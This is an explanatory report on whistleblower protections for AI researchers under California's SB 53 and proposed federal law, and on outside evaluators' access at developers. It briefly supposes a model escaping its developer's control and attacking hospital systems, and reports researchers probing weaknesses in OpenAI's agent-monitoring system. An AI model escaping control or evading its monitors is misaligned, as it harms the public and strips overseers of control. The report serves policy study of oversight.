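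LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the act. It does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of the act can bring fines of up to $1 million. It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read it more narrowly. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, who had supported an early draft, complained that legislators had "winnowed" it down to certain people and certain threats, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

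SB 53 covers only people employed under California law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive protects reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover most objections to a lawful plan. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a plan that is lawful in California might breach that duty.

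### A researcher who thinks a training plan reckless

Suppose a researcher at a large developer in San Francisco learns that the company will start training a new model before its monitoring system is ready. The plan breaks no law. She estimates a 3 percent chance that the model will escape the company's control and attack hospital computers, killing hundreds of people.

Her protection depends first on her job. If she works on preventing such incidents, she is a covered employee. If she prepares training data, the company could argue that she is not. The danger she fears fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. A court might have to decide whether a 3 percent risk is "material" and whether the danger is specific enough.

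SB 53 would protect her if she told her manager or the attorney general, but not if she posted her warning on social media, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, or took it to METR, whose staff might understand it better than the attorney general's would. Even a protected report might change nothing. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make the companies change course.

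If the company in the example had promised in its published framework to have monitors working before training began, the plan would breach the act and any employee could report it. If the researcher had instead objected that all the developers were moving too fast, she would probably have no protection, because she would be criticising a strategy rather than describing a specific danger.

### The federal bill

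The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It would also bar employers from making workers agree to arbitration before a dispute arises. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers former employees and independent contractors, and treats a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger as a violation. A researcher would be covered whichever team she worked on, but she would still have to describe a specific danger.

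The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against legislation with whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, 22 groups sent the responsible Senate committee a letter backing that act.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished as of 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the protections don't pass by either route before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.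 One new member, Scott Wiener, wrote several of California's AI laws and also wants federal whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Showing the evidence to someone else

A developer's employees can often see evidence of a danger but may not show it to outsiders. *Embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work temporarily inside a company, are the main attempt to solve this. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified, as long as it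 does not reveal what the company removed.

Anthropic's employees may not discuss model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information with METR, but they can otherwise speak to its staff as they would to colleagues. This lets them raise concerns with a partly independent organization. METR can investigate and publish but cannot stop a training run. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would matter to an employee who did not want her manager to know what she had said.

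Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic chose its examiner, METR. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, so it has less reason to please the developers than a paid consultant would, but it still depends on them for access. The other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

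OpenAI has kept more control over outside reviews. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR and Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face breach. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

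In a later pilot, one researcher from each nonprofit spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, although The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. xAI did not take part, though it has given METR access to models for other work.

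### The companies' case for secrecy

The developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders learn. A precise account of how a safeguard fails could help a criminal get past it, and Anthropic says some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors. Details of a model's training are also very valuable to competitors. OpenAI says its trade secrets matter to US national security.

An outside evaluator could leak such information accidentally. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier that year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator could also move to a rival and use what they know there.

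These reasons justify choosing recipients carefully, but not giving a company control over their conclusions. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as of 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, weeks after both had endorsed independent publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. One proposal, to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once, seems reasonable. Another, to have company staff watch evaluators work, would make it harder for employees to speak to them frankly.

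### Colleagues and outside support

Having company may be the condition that AI researchers meet best. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and two Anthropic researchers supported Coxon by name. People who go to the press anonymously have less company because they can't easily find one another. AIWI counted 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them about OpenAI and five about xAI. In one, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. The counts may partly reflect which companies reporters were watching.

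Staying anonymous is also getting harder. One of the 16 disclosures was that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with those records and identify who had access to the information. OpenAI's security staff also help handle some reports of possible legal or policy violations, which might deter a cautious employee from using even the company's own reporting channel.

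Insiders can now get outside help before they decide what to do. AIWI connects them with pro bono lawyers and with The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have control of their findings and protection from retaliation, which SB 53 does not give them. Members of Congress have also supported the dismissed OpenAI researchers.

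AI research has no licensing board, so a researcher who refuses to work on a training run can appeal only to her own judgement. A licensed civil engineer asked to approve an unsafe bridge can tell her employer that she would lose her licence if she signed. Before regulators could license AI researchers, they would have to agree on what competent AI research requires, and experts still disagree about that.

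### Who has to show that training is safe

No US authority has to approve a training run before it starts. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report before they release a new model, but they do not need permission to release it. The researcher in the example would have to persuade her company to stop, as the Thiokol engineers had to persuade their managers the night before the Challenger launch.

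If a developer had to complete a safety case before every major training run, an unfinished monitoring system would become a reason to wait. Writing a safety case is harder for a model than for a shuttle valve, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to rely on evidence about smaller models and the safeguards themselves.

A company that approved its own safety cases would be in much the same position as Boeing was when its employees certified its planes. METR, which reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is probably the nearest thing to an outside judge. It published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November, so they could inform later decisions but could not have delayed the work the report described. An outside judge would need to see the safety case before training began and have the power to delay training.

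Two bills in Congress would give the government the power to halt AI work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", so the government would have to establish the danger first. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. People who doubted a project's safety would not have to prove anything, but the pause would also stop projects that might have passed a review.

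The burden of proof is absent at all five developers, and livelihood and outside backing depend more on the individual than on the company. The known differences between the developers are in the other four conditions.

| Company | Permission to speak | Independent recipient, beyond what the law provides | Evidence shown to outsiders | Company of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published policy; trade secrets excluded | Partial: outside assessors, with OpenAI redacting confidential material | Three-week pilot with METR and Redwood | 330 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*; dismissed researchers say colleagues are now afraid |
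| Anthropic | Updated policy; architecture excluded from talks with METR | Partial: METR can publish without approval but cannot stop work | Six METR staff with employee-like access | 533 signers; two researchers backed Coxon by name |
| Google DeepMind | No published policy in mid-2025 | None known | METR's pilot in early 2026 | 191 signers from all of Google |
| Meta | No published policy in mid-2025 | None known | METR's pilot in early 2026 | 62 signers |
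| xAI | No published policy in mid-2025 | None known | Some model access for METR | Mostly anonymous reports to journalists |
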